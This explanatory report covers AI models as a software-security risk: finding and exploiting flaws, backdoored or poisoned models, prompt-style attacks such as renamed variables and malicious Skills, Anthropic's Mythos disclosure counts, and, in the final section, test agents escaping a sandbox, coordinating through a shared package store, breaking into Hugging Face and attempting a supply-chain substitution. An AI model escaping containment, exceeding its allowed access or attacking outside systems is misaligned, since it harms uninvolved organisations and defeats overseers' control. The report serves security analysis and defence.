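# AI models as an attack vector: finding flaws in deployed software and hiding malicious code in patches

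## How a model could become a route of attack

For some years programmers have used large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code, to help them write software. At first the model mostly answered questions in a chat window and a person did the rest. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) says coding agents became practical in the autumn of 2025. A coding agent is a program that lets a model open files, run commands, read the results and continue without waiting for a person. It can search software for security flaws, test its guesses by running code, and write patches for the flaws it finds.

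This already happens at some scale. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a program with the security firm Trail of Bits that lends engineers and OpenAI's models to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 72 codebases under review, 2,055 reported issues, 679 written fixes and 472 fixes accepted by the projects.

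A model that can find flaws in software that millions of people run can also help someone break into that software. Models also write fixes, and if a project accepted a fix containing malicious code, that code would reach everyone who installs the program. The two risks depend on different abilities and require different evidence to assess, but they are connected because the more flaws models find, the more fixes a project has to take in, often with the same few people to review them.

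### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. OpenAI reports that its models found a 23-year-old memory error in the operating system OpenBSD that could let an ordinary local user take full control of the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet because the software's maintainers do not know of it. The OpenBSD error was a zero-day until OpenBSD's developers learned of it. People use the term loosely. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines only the attack, while TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw from the attack and from the exploit.

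An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. One of OpenAI's models produced 24 exploits for the Linux kernel, each of which raises a local user's privileges. A patch is a change to source code meant to remove a flaw. For example, one patch stops aiohttp, a Python networking library, from widening the scope of saved cookies when it reloads them.

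A payload is the part of the code that carries out the attacker's purpose. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a dozen fake Python libraries that researchers found in 2018, with names like "diango" in place of the popular "django". They did everything the real library does, but their payload could also open a remote command line on the victim's computer. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or hidden behaviour in a program or model, that someone put there on purpose. The best-known example is SUNBURST, which the security firm FireEye discovered in December 2020 in SolarWinds' network management product, Orion.

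A program's software supply chain is all the code, people, tools and services involved in making it and delivering it to users. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or updates they trust, as the SUNBURST malware did when SolarWinds' customers installed routine updates. CISA notes that a patch can carry such an attack.

A backdoor can look exactly like a vulnerability. What makes it a backdoor is that somebody meant it.

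### One patch, from the model to the user's machine

Suppose a model writes a fix for a crash in a widely used Python library. The fix goes through roughly eight steps before it reaches a user's laptop, and at each step somebody trusts something without checking it.

1. The model writes the patch. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) shows what this involves: the Georgia Tech team gave each agent a code repository, an input that makes the program crash and the log of the crash, and asked for a patch. (They tried ten agent configurations on 63 real crashes.) Whoever runs such an agent trusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also trust the company that serves the model, and every file, web page and package the agent read along the way.

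2. Someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or refuse. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes into the project. Careful programmes put a human check before this point. Google DeepMind (2025) said that human researchers review every patch from its agent CodeMender before submitting it, and Trail of Bits engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it. The maintainer trusts the submitter's account and, to some degree, the submitter's explanation of what the change does.

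3. The maintainer reviews the code. Everything now rests on one or two people's attention and on how well they know that corner of the program. Some projects put more models in front of the reviewer. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Google's Chrome team has a fixing agent propose patches, a critic agent choose one, and further agents write tests before a developer looks. That probably catches plenty of slips. It does less against deliberate manipulation, since, as Vyskočil and colleagues object, if someone can trick one agent they might trick two.

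4. Automated tests run, usually before or during the review. They check what their authors thought to check. A test for our crash would feed the program the old input and confirm that it no longer falls over. It would not notice an extra branch that runs only for one particular user name.

5. The build pipeline, the automated system that tests source code and turns it into the files users install, produces the new version. The project trusts the build server, the compiler and every component the server downloads. SolarWinds was unlucky here: the attackers got an implant onto its build server and inserted SUNBURST there, where no amount of reading the source code would have revealed it.

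6. The project or vendor signs the file. A digital signature ties the file to whoever holds the signing key and exposes any later alteration. It cannot vouch for what went in earlier. MITRE's *Deliver Uncompromised* (2021), from an American non-profit research organisation, describes intelligence services that insert malware before a company compiles or signs its code. If our patch was malicious from the start, the signature on it is perfectly valid.

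7. The file goes to a package registry, a public store from which programmers download components. Python's is called PyPI. Users trust the registry to serve the right file, and they trust themselves, or their coding agent, to ask for the right name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* is about that last point: *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) argues that agents are especially exposed because they run the install command without inspecting the package.

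8. An automatic update installs the new version, often with high privileges and without asking anyone. In 2017 Russian hackers spread the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax accounting software, and it went on to disrupt shipping and healthcare far from Ukraine. The owner of the machine trusts everyone in the chain, mostly without knowing that they exist.

Signing and the registry's own checks can at best confirm that the user received what the project released. They do not assess whether the project should have accepted the patch, so evaluating its content depends almost entirely on review and tests.

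The aiohttp library followed most of this path in June 2026. Trail of Bits privately reported ten issues, found through AI-assisted research and validated by its engineers, but the maintainers wrote the fixes themselves within hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The project's own page, aio-libs, records that the fixes shipped in version 3.14.1. AI can find a bug without writing the patch, and the tally of 472 accepted fixes does not separate the lines a model wrote from the lines an engineer wrote. The tally shows that many fixes reach projects this way, but it is less clear how much of their code was written by a model.

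### Four causes

Bad code from a model can have four quite different histories.

A model may cause harm by doing what a malicious user asks, such as writing an exploit or a patch with hidden malicious code. Companies that host models try to filter out such requests, but Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without the filters.

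Someone may instead tamper with the model or with what it reads, so that an innocent request produces harmful output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how model files on public hubs can contain malicious behaviour that a trigger activates. Rescorla's example is a coding model that writes insecure code only when it works for particular organisations. An attacker may not need to change the model's weights. In *NameTrap* (2026), the attacker only renames variables in the source code that an agent reads, which steers the agent towards writing vulnerable code. Reminding the agent in the prompt to consider security did not reliably prevent this.

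The model may also pursue something its users would not want, even though no user requested the harm and no outsider interfered. Vyskočil and colleagues list this separately as the "evil agent risk".

And then there is honest error. The model lacks some piece of knowledge, or makes up an answer, and the patch is wrong.

Rescorla divides the ways an agent can work against its operator slightly differently: a malicious model or provider, a system that misbehaves on its own, and an outside attacker who feeds the agent malicious input. He includes error, hallucination and badly phrased instructions in the second group. For patches, it seems better to separate error from harmful conduct that nobody requested. Errors have no aim, so ordinary testing should find them about as often as it finds human errors, but harmful conduct that serves a goal might occur exactly where people don't test.

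The code in a patch does not reveal how a flaw got there. For example, a program might read from a block of 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and a patch might be meant to stop it reading past the end. If the patch checks that the position is "at most 64" instead of "at most 63", the program can still read one byte past the block. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and models make it too. But the same patch, character for character, could also come from a model whose user requested the flaw, a tampered model responding to a trigger, or a model acting unasked.

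Models sometimes invent the name of a package that does not exist, and an attacker who registers that name can put malware behind it. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can also use a malicious Skill, a file of standing instructions that an agent loads for its tasks, to make the model produce such a name. A line that imports the wrong package could therefore be an accident or the result of an attack. The scanners and AI auditors that Liu and colleagues tested had difficulty spotting the malicious Skills.

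Rescorla points out that a customer cannot practically inspect a model's weights for malicious design, and that malice is hard to tell from ordinary misbehaviour because all models misbehave some of the time. Investigators therefore have to look beyond the patch to the prompt, the agent's log, the files it read, and what happens when they repeat the request with a clean copy of the model. A single bad patch is usually not a strong sign of malice, but a flaw that appears only when the request comes from one company is.

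The cause of a malicious patch matters little to a maintainer who must accept or refuse it today. Rescorla recommends assuming that the model in an agent is as malicious as it could be and limiting the damage it can do. Vyskočil and colleagues likewise treat the agent, the text it reads and the code it produces as untrusted. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to prevent a repeat, because banning a user would not fix poisoned weights and retraining the model would not remove a malicious file from the repository.

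### Who has raised the concern, and what would bear on it

Most public warnings have been about break-ins. They intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) objected that a for-profit company should not make such release decisions. Rescorla judges in a July 2026 working draft that attackers currently have the advantage, because they have similar tools to defenders, will probably find the same flaws, and can exploit them before defenders have distributed a patch.

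Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them, and the number of flaws is finite, as Holley of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, has argued. AppSec Santa reports that Google's Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Rescorla grants that the finite supply of flaws may eventually favor defenders, but he doubts that it helps in the short term. He discounts Mozilla's own success because Mozilla had early access to Mythos, a head start that most projects don't get.

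Fewer people have written about malicious patches. Purewal (2026) gives the most direct warning in *Claude Mythos*, describing "a poisoned model contributing flawed or malicious 'fixes' to widely used systems" and how far the damage could spread. Purewal was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, and cites no case in which this has happened. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that AI tools may insert malicious code without the user's knowledge, and that an agent may run such code almost as soon as it has written it, before anyone has read it. Rescorla addresses the risk indirectly. Discussing plans to have models rewrite old software in safer programming languages, he observes that nobody can easily review so much new code, so engineers are "forced to trust" it.

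Supply-chain attacks are older than any of these models, and CISA's 2021 guide lists examples that did not involve AI. A tampered model would mainly increase an attack's reach, because it could write patches for thousands of projects, whereas a corrupt human contributor works on only a handful.

A count of suspected flaws is weak evidence that models could help attackers break into systems. OpenAI itself says that its models produce many false positives, and of the hundreds of possible issues they flagged in the Linux kernel, it lists working demonstrations for 32. A confirmed exploit is much stronger evidence, and one that works against a live, defended system is stronger still. The concern would shrink if most of the flaws models find proved impossible to exploit, or if defenders regularly fixed them before attackers could use them.

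The decisive evidence that models can be used to attack software through patches would be a harmful change that a model wrote, that passed a project's normal review, and that reached users. A laboratory demonstration that someone can train a model to write such changes shows that this is possible, but not that the changes would pass review. Evidence that the risk is low has to come from tests that would reveal a problem if there were one, such as an experiment that hides known bad patches among good ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because good backdoors are hard to notice. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed in the company's network for months.

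AppSec Santa notes that the Chrome team's post gives figures on speed and volume, but not the number of patches that the team later withdrew or that broke something else. Until projects publish how often AI-written patches go wrong by accident, nobody will be able to tell when they go wrong more often than accidents would explain.

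## Claude Mythos and the search for flaws in open-source software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April 2026. The same day it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Since May it has published counts of how many suspected flaws its models reported, how many of those outside experts confirmed, and how many the projects have fixed. According to these counts, most suspected flaws do not reach a released fix.

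### How a language model finds a flaw

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple set-up. They put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They then start a coding agent inside it and ask it, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. They run many agents and point each one at a different file, which makes the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. To save effort, they first have the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and start with the highest-ranked files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that takes in raw data from the internet might get a 5.

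Each agent reads the code and guesses what could go wrong. It runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where useful, and repeats the process if the guess fails. If the flaw seems real, the agent builds an input that triggers it and writes a report with steps to reproduce the result. A final agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is genuine and worth attention, since some valid bugs affect one user in a million.

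One of the flaws that Mythos found this way had been in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, for 16 years. When FFmpeg decodes a block of pixels, it sometimes has to look at the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same "slice" of the frame. It keeps a table recording which slice each block belongs to. The table's entries can hold numbers up to 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices can go far higher. Every entry starts at 65,535, which means that the position doesn't belong to a slice yet. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so this caused no problems. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a neighbouring block in the same slice, writes outside its allotted memory, and crashes.

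Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. The Atlantic Council notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz has done this continuously for critical projects since 2016. Fuzzing scales well because it needs no understanding of the program, but it missed this bug for the same reason. Random changes to a video file will almost never produce a frame with 65,536 slices, while someone who has read the code and noticed the mismatch knows to try one.

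Fuzzers also depend on the program doing something visibly wrong, such as crashing, so they can miss a flaw that makes a login page let in the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos finds many such logic flaws because it can compare a function's evident purpose with what it does. Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors, though. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access as a program runs, separates real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. No tool does the same for logic flaws, so a person has to decide whether each one is real.

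### What became of 23,019 candidates

Anthropic published the first full set of counts on 22 May 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) directed an open-source security mailing list to the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. The final column below shows the average change per day over the 164 days between the two dates.

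| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Fixed by the project | 97 | 629 | 3 |

As of May, reviewers had confirmed 90.8% of the roughly 1,900 findings they had checked. These were not a random sample, so applying that rate to all 23,019 candidates, which would give about 20,900 vulnerabilities in open-source software, could be misleading. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that the model rates most severe for review. It says experts had by then assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical, which must have been about nine-tenths of everything reviewed. Only 27% of all candidates had such a rating. That leaves roughly 150 reviewed findings as evidence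 about almost 17,000 lower-rated ones. Those 150 seem to have been confirmed at about the same rate as the rest, which is mildly reassuring, but the group is small and Anthropic may have had particular reasons for checking them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that nobody has sorted through yet. Its "true positives" include duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because they sit in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Maintainers apply a stricter test, asking whether the problem is new, whether anyone can reach it, and whether it falls within what the project promises to protect. The security firm VulnCheck describes one maintainer who received five findings from Mythos, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false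 positives. Five findings are too few to say much about thousands, but they show that a maintainer's count can be far lower than a reviewer's.

Mythos was less reliable at rating severity than at finding real flaws. Of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 kept a high or critical rating after review, meaning that reviewers downgraded about three in ten of the real ones. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement, with human experts giving exactly the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The review of 1,752 findings deserves more weight because its sample is larger. Anthropic used it to project that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 high or critical candidates in the May count would be confirmed at that severity, which is a fair estimate if the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

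The "reported" row in the table isn't a subset of the row above it, so it is a poor guide to the number of confirmed findings in either month. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to send findings without waiting for a review, and by May it had sent 1,129 of these. If the May total of reports includes them, as the November total does, then fewer than 500 of the 1,726 confirmed findings had reached a maintainer. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out with no independent check.

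The November confirmation rate is higher, at 94.2%, and is based on more than three times as many findings. This makes a sharp drop in the rate less likely among the remaining high-severity candidates. It provides little evidence about the low-severity ones, because the firms still review the serious findings first.

### Why the fixes lag behind

On average, Anthropic's models produced 91 candidates a day, maintainers received 21 reports a day, and projects fixed 3 flaws a day. These figures are rough because the November dashboard covers several Claude models as well as Mythos, and because Anthropic had just removed many duplicates from the reported total, so the number of reports sent was higher. Still, the number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,450 in November. If Anthropic stopped reporting today and projects kept fixing flaws at the same pace, they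 would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90 days that researchers conventionally give a project before they publish details. Some projects fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those fixes. And maintainers had more reports than they could handle, so some asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, because their 90 days ran out in August. Even if all 629 fixes counted by November were for those reports, which they surely weren't, six in ten would still be open. Unannounced fixes and duplicates may explain part of this, but the shortage of people to handle the reports probably explains more.

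Companies that repair their own code move much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. These companies employ the people who write the fixes, so they don't have to wait for a volunteer to respond to a report. A high or critical bug that Mythos finds in an open-source project takes two weeks to patch on average, once someone gets to it.

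In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to help maintainers deal with the flood of reports. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund that Anthropic added later, which provides $35 million in credits for using Claude, part of it for automating scans and patches. The credits pay for model use, but maintainers' time is the scarce resource. The fund will help if models can take over more of the repair work, which depends on how good their patches are.

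OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, periodically scans projects that opt in, using the company's strongest models, and sends the reports to maintainers without human review. Each report explains the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when available, how to fix it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this change to a backlog, as the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that Anthropic might have to relax its rule of human review, and had promised to say so publicly if it did.

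Before the launch, penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, checked 97 high and critical findings that an early version had made in 48 projects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 1 was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL, whose library encrypts much of the internet's traffic, found the raw reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit. But the sample again excludes less severe findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about what a project considers a threat.

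OSS Scanner suits teams with spare capacity. Anthropic says it is for projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports. Unvalidated findings carry no 90-day deadline, which is easier on volunteers but also removes one source of pressure to fix them. The service should speed up reporting, but it does little for the projects that are furthest behind.

### The Firefox test

Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server without a login. No person helped after the first request. The flaw was in FreeBSD's file-sharing service, which copied data from an incoming message into a block of memory with 96 bytes of room left. The only length check allowed 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block. Compilers often guard against this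 by placing a known value after the block and checking that it hasn't changed. The compiler setting used here added that guard only to blocks of text characters, and the programmers had declared this one as a block of whole numbers, so it was unprotected.

Anthropic used old flaws in Firefox to measure how well models exploit flaws they are given. It had worked with Mozilla to find the flaws in version 147 using Opus 4.6, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mythos made five attempts from each, 250 in all. An attempt succeeded if Mythos read a secret and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript on a web page should never be able to do. Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

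Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred attempts during the earlier work, before Anthropic had made a formal test of it. People often compare that 2 with the 181 as if both came from the same 250 trials. Because they didn't, a ratio of ninety to one is meaningless, but the difference is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

The test conditions described in the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, matter more. Mythos attacked only Firefox's JavaScript engine, in a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, with the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence removed. The sandbox stops someone who has broken into a web page's process from reaching the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would need a second exploit to get out of it. Mythos also didn't have to find the crashes itself. Anthropic, which sells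 the model, designed, ran and marked the test.

Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Whichever crash it started from, the model tended to examine the others and choose those two as the most promising. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos still did better than the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly did better than it had before, and Anthropic suspects it had been spending its effort on the two best bugs without being able to turn them into a working exploit. Across both versions of the test, Mythos used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one.

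The 181 successes therefore measure how reliably Mythos can recognise and exploit a good bug, not how many separate ways into Firefox it found. For an attacker, reliability matters more than the number of bugs, because one way in is enough.

Tests outside Anthropic found a similar limit. In partners' tests, an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, though the network had no active defenders. It failed to finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment or find a new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox. Carlini and colleagues, however, report that Mythos wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. On Linux, several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could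 not exploit any of them. As a local user, it was able to take over the machine by chaining up to four flaws.

### How special is Mythos?

Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and he blames a credulous press for the idea. He also finds the data suspicious, because Anthropic reported many flaws but few patches and would not release the details.

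Whether Schneier's first point holds depends largely on the date and on which skill one means. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that by June sceptics could point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic itself had written in May that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, so it would be wrong to claim that only Mythos could find such flaws. There is better evidence that Mythos was ahead when it appeared. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The security company XBOW called Mythos a "significant step up" on its own test of web exploits. Mythos's biggest measured lead is in writing exploits, but Schneier's sentence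 is about finding flaws.

Sceptics also cite a test in which small open models, cheap enough for almost anyone to run, found one of the bugs that Anthropic had highlighted. How much this proves depends on whether the testers showed the models where to look. In a large program, most of the work is finding the right few lines, and a model that receives only the faulty function does not have to do that work. When Anthropic searched OpenBSD, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

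A small model that can recognise the bug in an isolated function might still be useful, since an attacker could run it on every function in the program. That would work only if it didn't also flag the functions without bugs. A model that flags everything will find every publicised bug but be useless. A fair comparison would give the small models whole projects, including corrected versions of the faulty code, and count false alarms as well as real bugs found. Until someone does that, the test is decent evidence that understanding a known flaw no longer takes a large model, but weak evidence that small models can replace Mythos in a search.

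Schneier's complaint about the data is weaker now that the dashboard links to a ledger of 7,349 entries, each with a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full report. Anthropic publishes each report once its disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. Most of the reports are still unpublished. The hashes prevent Anthropic from rewriting a finding without detection, but they don't prove that the finding was right, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. By November the findings had received 733 public identifiers, though one flaw can have two.

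Mythos's lead over other models also looks narrow in Anthropic's latest figures. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, against 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. The two models are roughly equal on Anthropic's other evaluations of this skill, according to a footnote to the announcement cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Carlini and colleagues had stopped relying on rediscovery tests in April, partly because a model may remember a published flaw from its training data.

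Mozilla's experience is harder to dismiss because it searched current Firefox code. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of scanning during the year left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. This bears on the argument that defenders will eventually run out of flaws to fix. Firefox does seem to be getting cleaner, but so far "fewer bugs left" has meant fewer bugs that the current model can find.

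### Unfixed findings and published fixes

The results of this search are themselves a risk, because anyone who stole them would learn of the flaws without paying to find them. According to the November figures, maintainers knew of about 4,450 flaws they hadn't fixed, about 4,100 confirmed findings had not been sent out as reviewed reports, and more than 31,000 candidates had not been examined by any outside firm. These groups overlap, and many of the candidates will turn out to be worthless. The good ones come with a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and often an input that triggers it. Copies are stored at Anthropic, at six security firms and in the inboxes of hundreds of projects, some of which are surely less secure than others.

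In April 2026, the month of the announcement, people without authorisation gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. Access to the model doesn't give access to the flaws it has already found. But Anthropic argued that a restricted release would give defenders a head start, which only works while others are kept out. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access, each of which had to meet security requirements.

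The fixes create the other hazard, because a patch to an open-source program is public and shows exactly which lines were wrong. Researchers may withhold their description of a flaw for weeks after the patch, but anyone can read the patch itself in the meantime. Everyone who hasn't installed the update is running software with a published weakness.

Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that a small patch could reveal. The kernel stored a set of network addresses as a row of bits, one for each address. When a user added an address, the kernel checked that it was within the permitted range and only then rounded it down to the start of its network block. Rounding could turn 10.0.127.255 into 10.0.0.0, which is 32,767 addresses lower. The kernel checked the upper limit again after rounding but not the lower one, so it could change bits in memory outside the set. Any repair has to deal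 with the missing lower check, so anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what an unpatched machine lacks.

Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take an expert a long time, and the delay protected people who were slow to update. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and when they asked for an exploit for each, more than half of the attempts succeeded without further help. They also say that Mythos has written in hours exploits that professional testers expected to take weeks. The thousand OpenBSD search runs averaged under $20 each, and an attacker who has a published patch can skip most of that searching. But writing an exploit for a difficult flaw will take longer than an average search run, so the $20 figure can't be used to estimate the cost of an exploit.

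The Linux experiment had easier conditions than a real attack. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues published need a network permission that most well-secured machines disable. Both flaws had been public for over a year, so the model might have read about them in training, although Carlini and colleagues doubt this because Mythos wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. Both exploits also assume that the attacker already has an account on the machine. Machines that run an old kernel with that permission enabled and let other people log in are still at risk.

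Mythos is no longer the only model whose developer considers it dangerous in this way. On 1 September 2026, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI assigned the label itself, and a company might have commercial reasons to make its model sound impressive, but the label also brought restrictions that OpenAI would presumably have preferred to avoid.

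Anthropic advises software developers to shorten their patch cycles and get fixes to users as fast as they can. This is clearly right against attackers who read patches. But maintainers who are already thousands of reports behind would have to accept changes more quickly, including some proposed by a model, and so spend less time reading each one.

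## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, and that one model had published a malicious package on PyPI. The systems in these incidents belonged to outsiders who didn't know about the tests, unlike the copies of software that Anthropic set up for Mythos to attack in the Firefox and Linux tests.

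Two accounts of the Hugging Face case appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. They took no fee, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

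### An impossible task

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that retrieves a "flag", a secret string that proves the break-in. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only that vulnerability, but some of the vulnerabilities can't be exploited. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

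OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, to contain the agents. The agents could reach only a few things from inside, including Artifactory, a store from which they installed software packages. They all shared it, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out how to leave messages there for the others.

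Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on the board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

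The impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. If every task that no model has solved counts as impossible, these tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. Agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to it, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the route the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different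 route.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next morning another upload, a specially made dataset, caused a Hugging Face server to expose some of its internal files, including credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

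The damage to Hugging Face's users was small by comparison. The only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, according to an account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

On 13 July one of the agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request with the harmless-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics". Its description asked people not to merge it. Nobody did, and no release contained the change. But opening the request was enough to make Hugging Face's automated tests run the agent's code before any review, so review could not prevent the code from running.

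Another agent tried a supply-chain attack on OpenAI. It got Artifactory to store software of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted file, so any machine requesting that file could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine received it.

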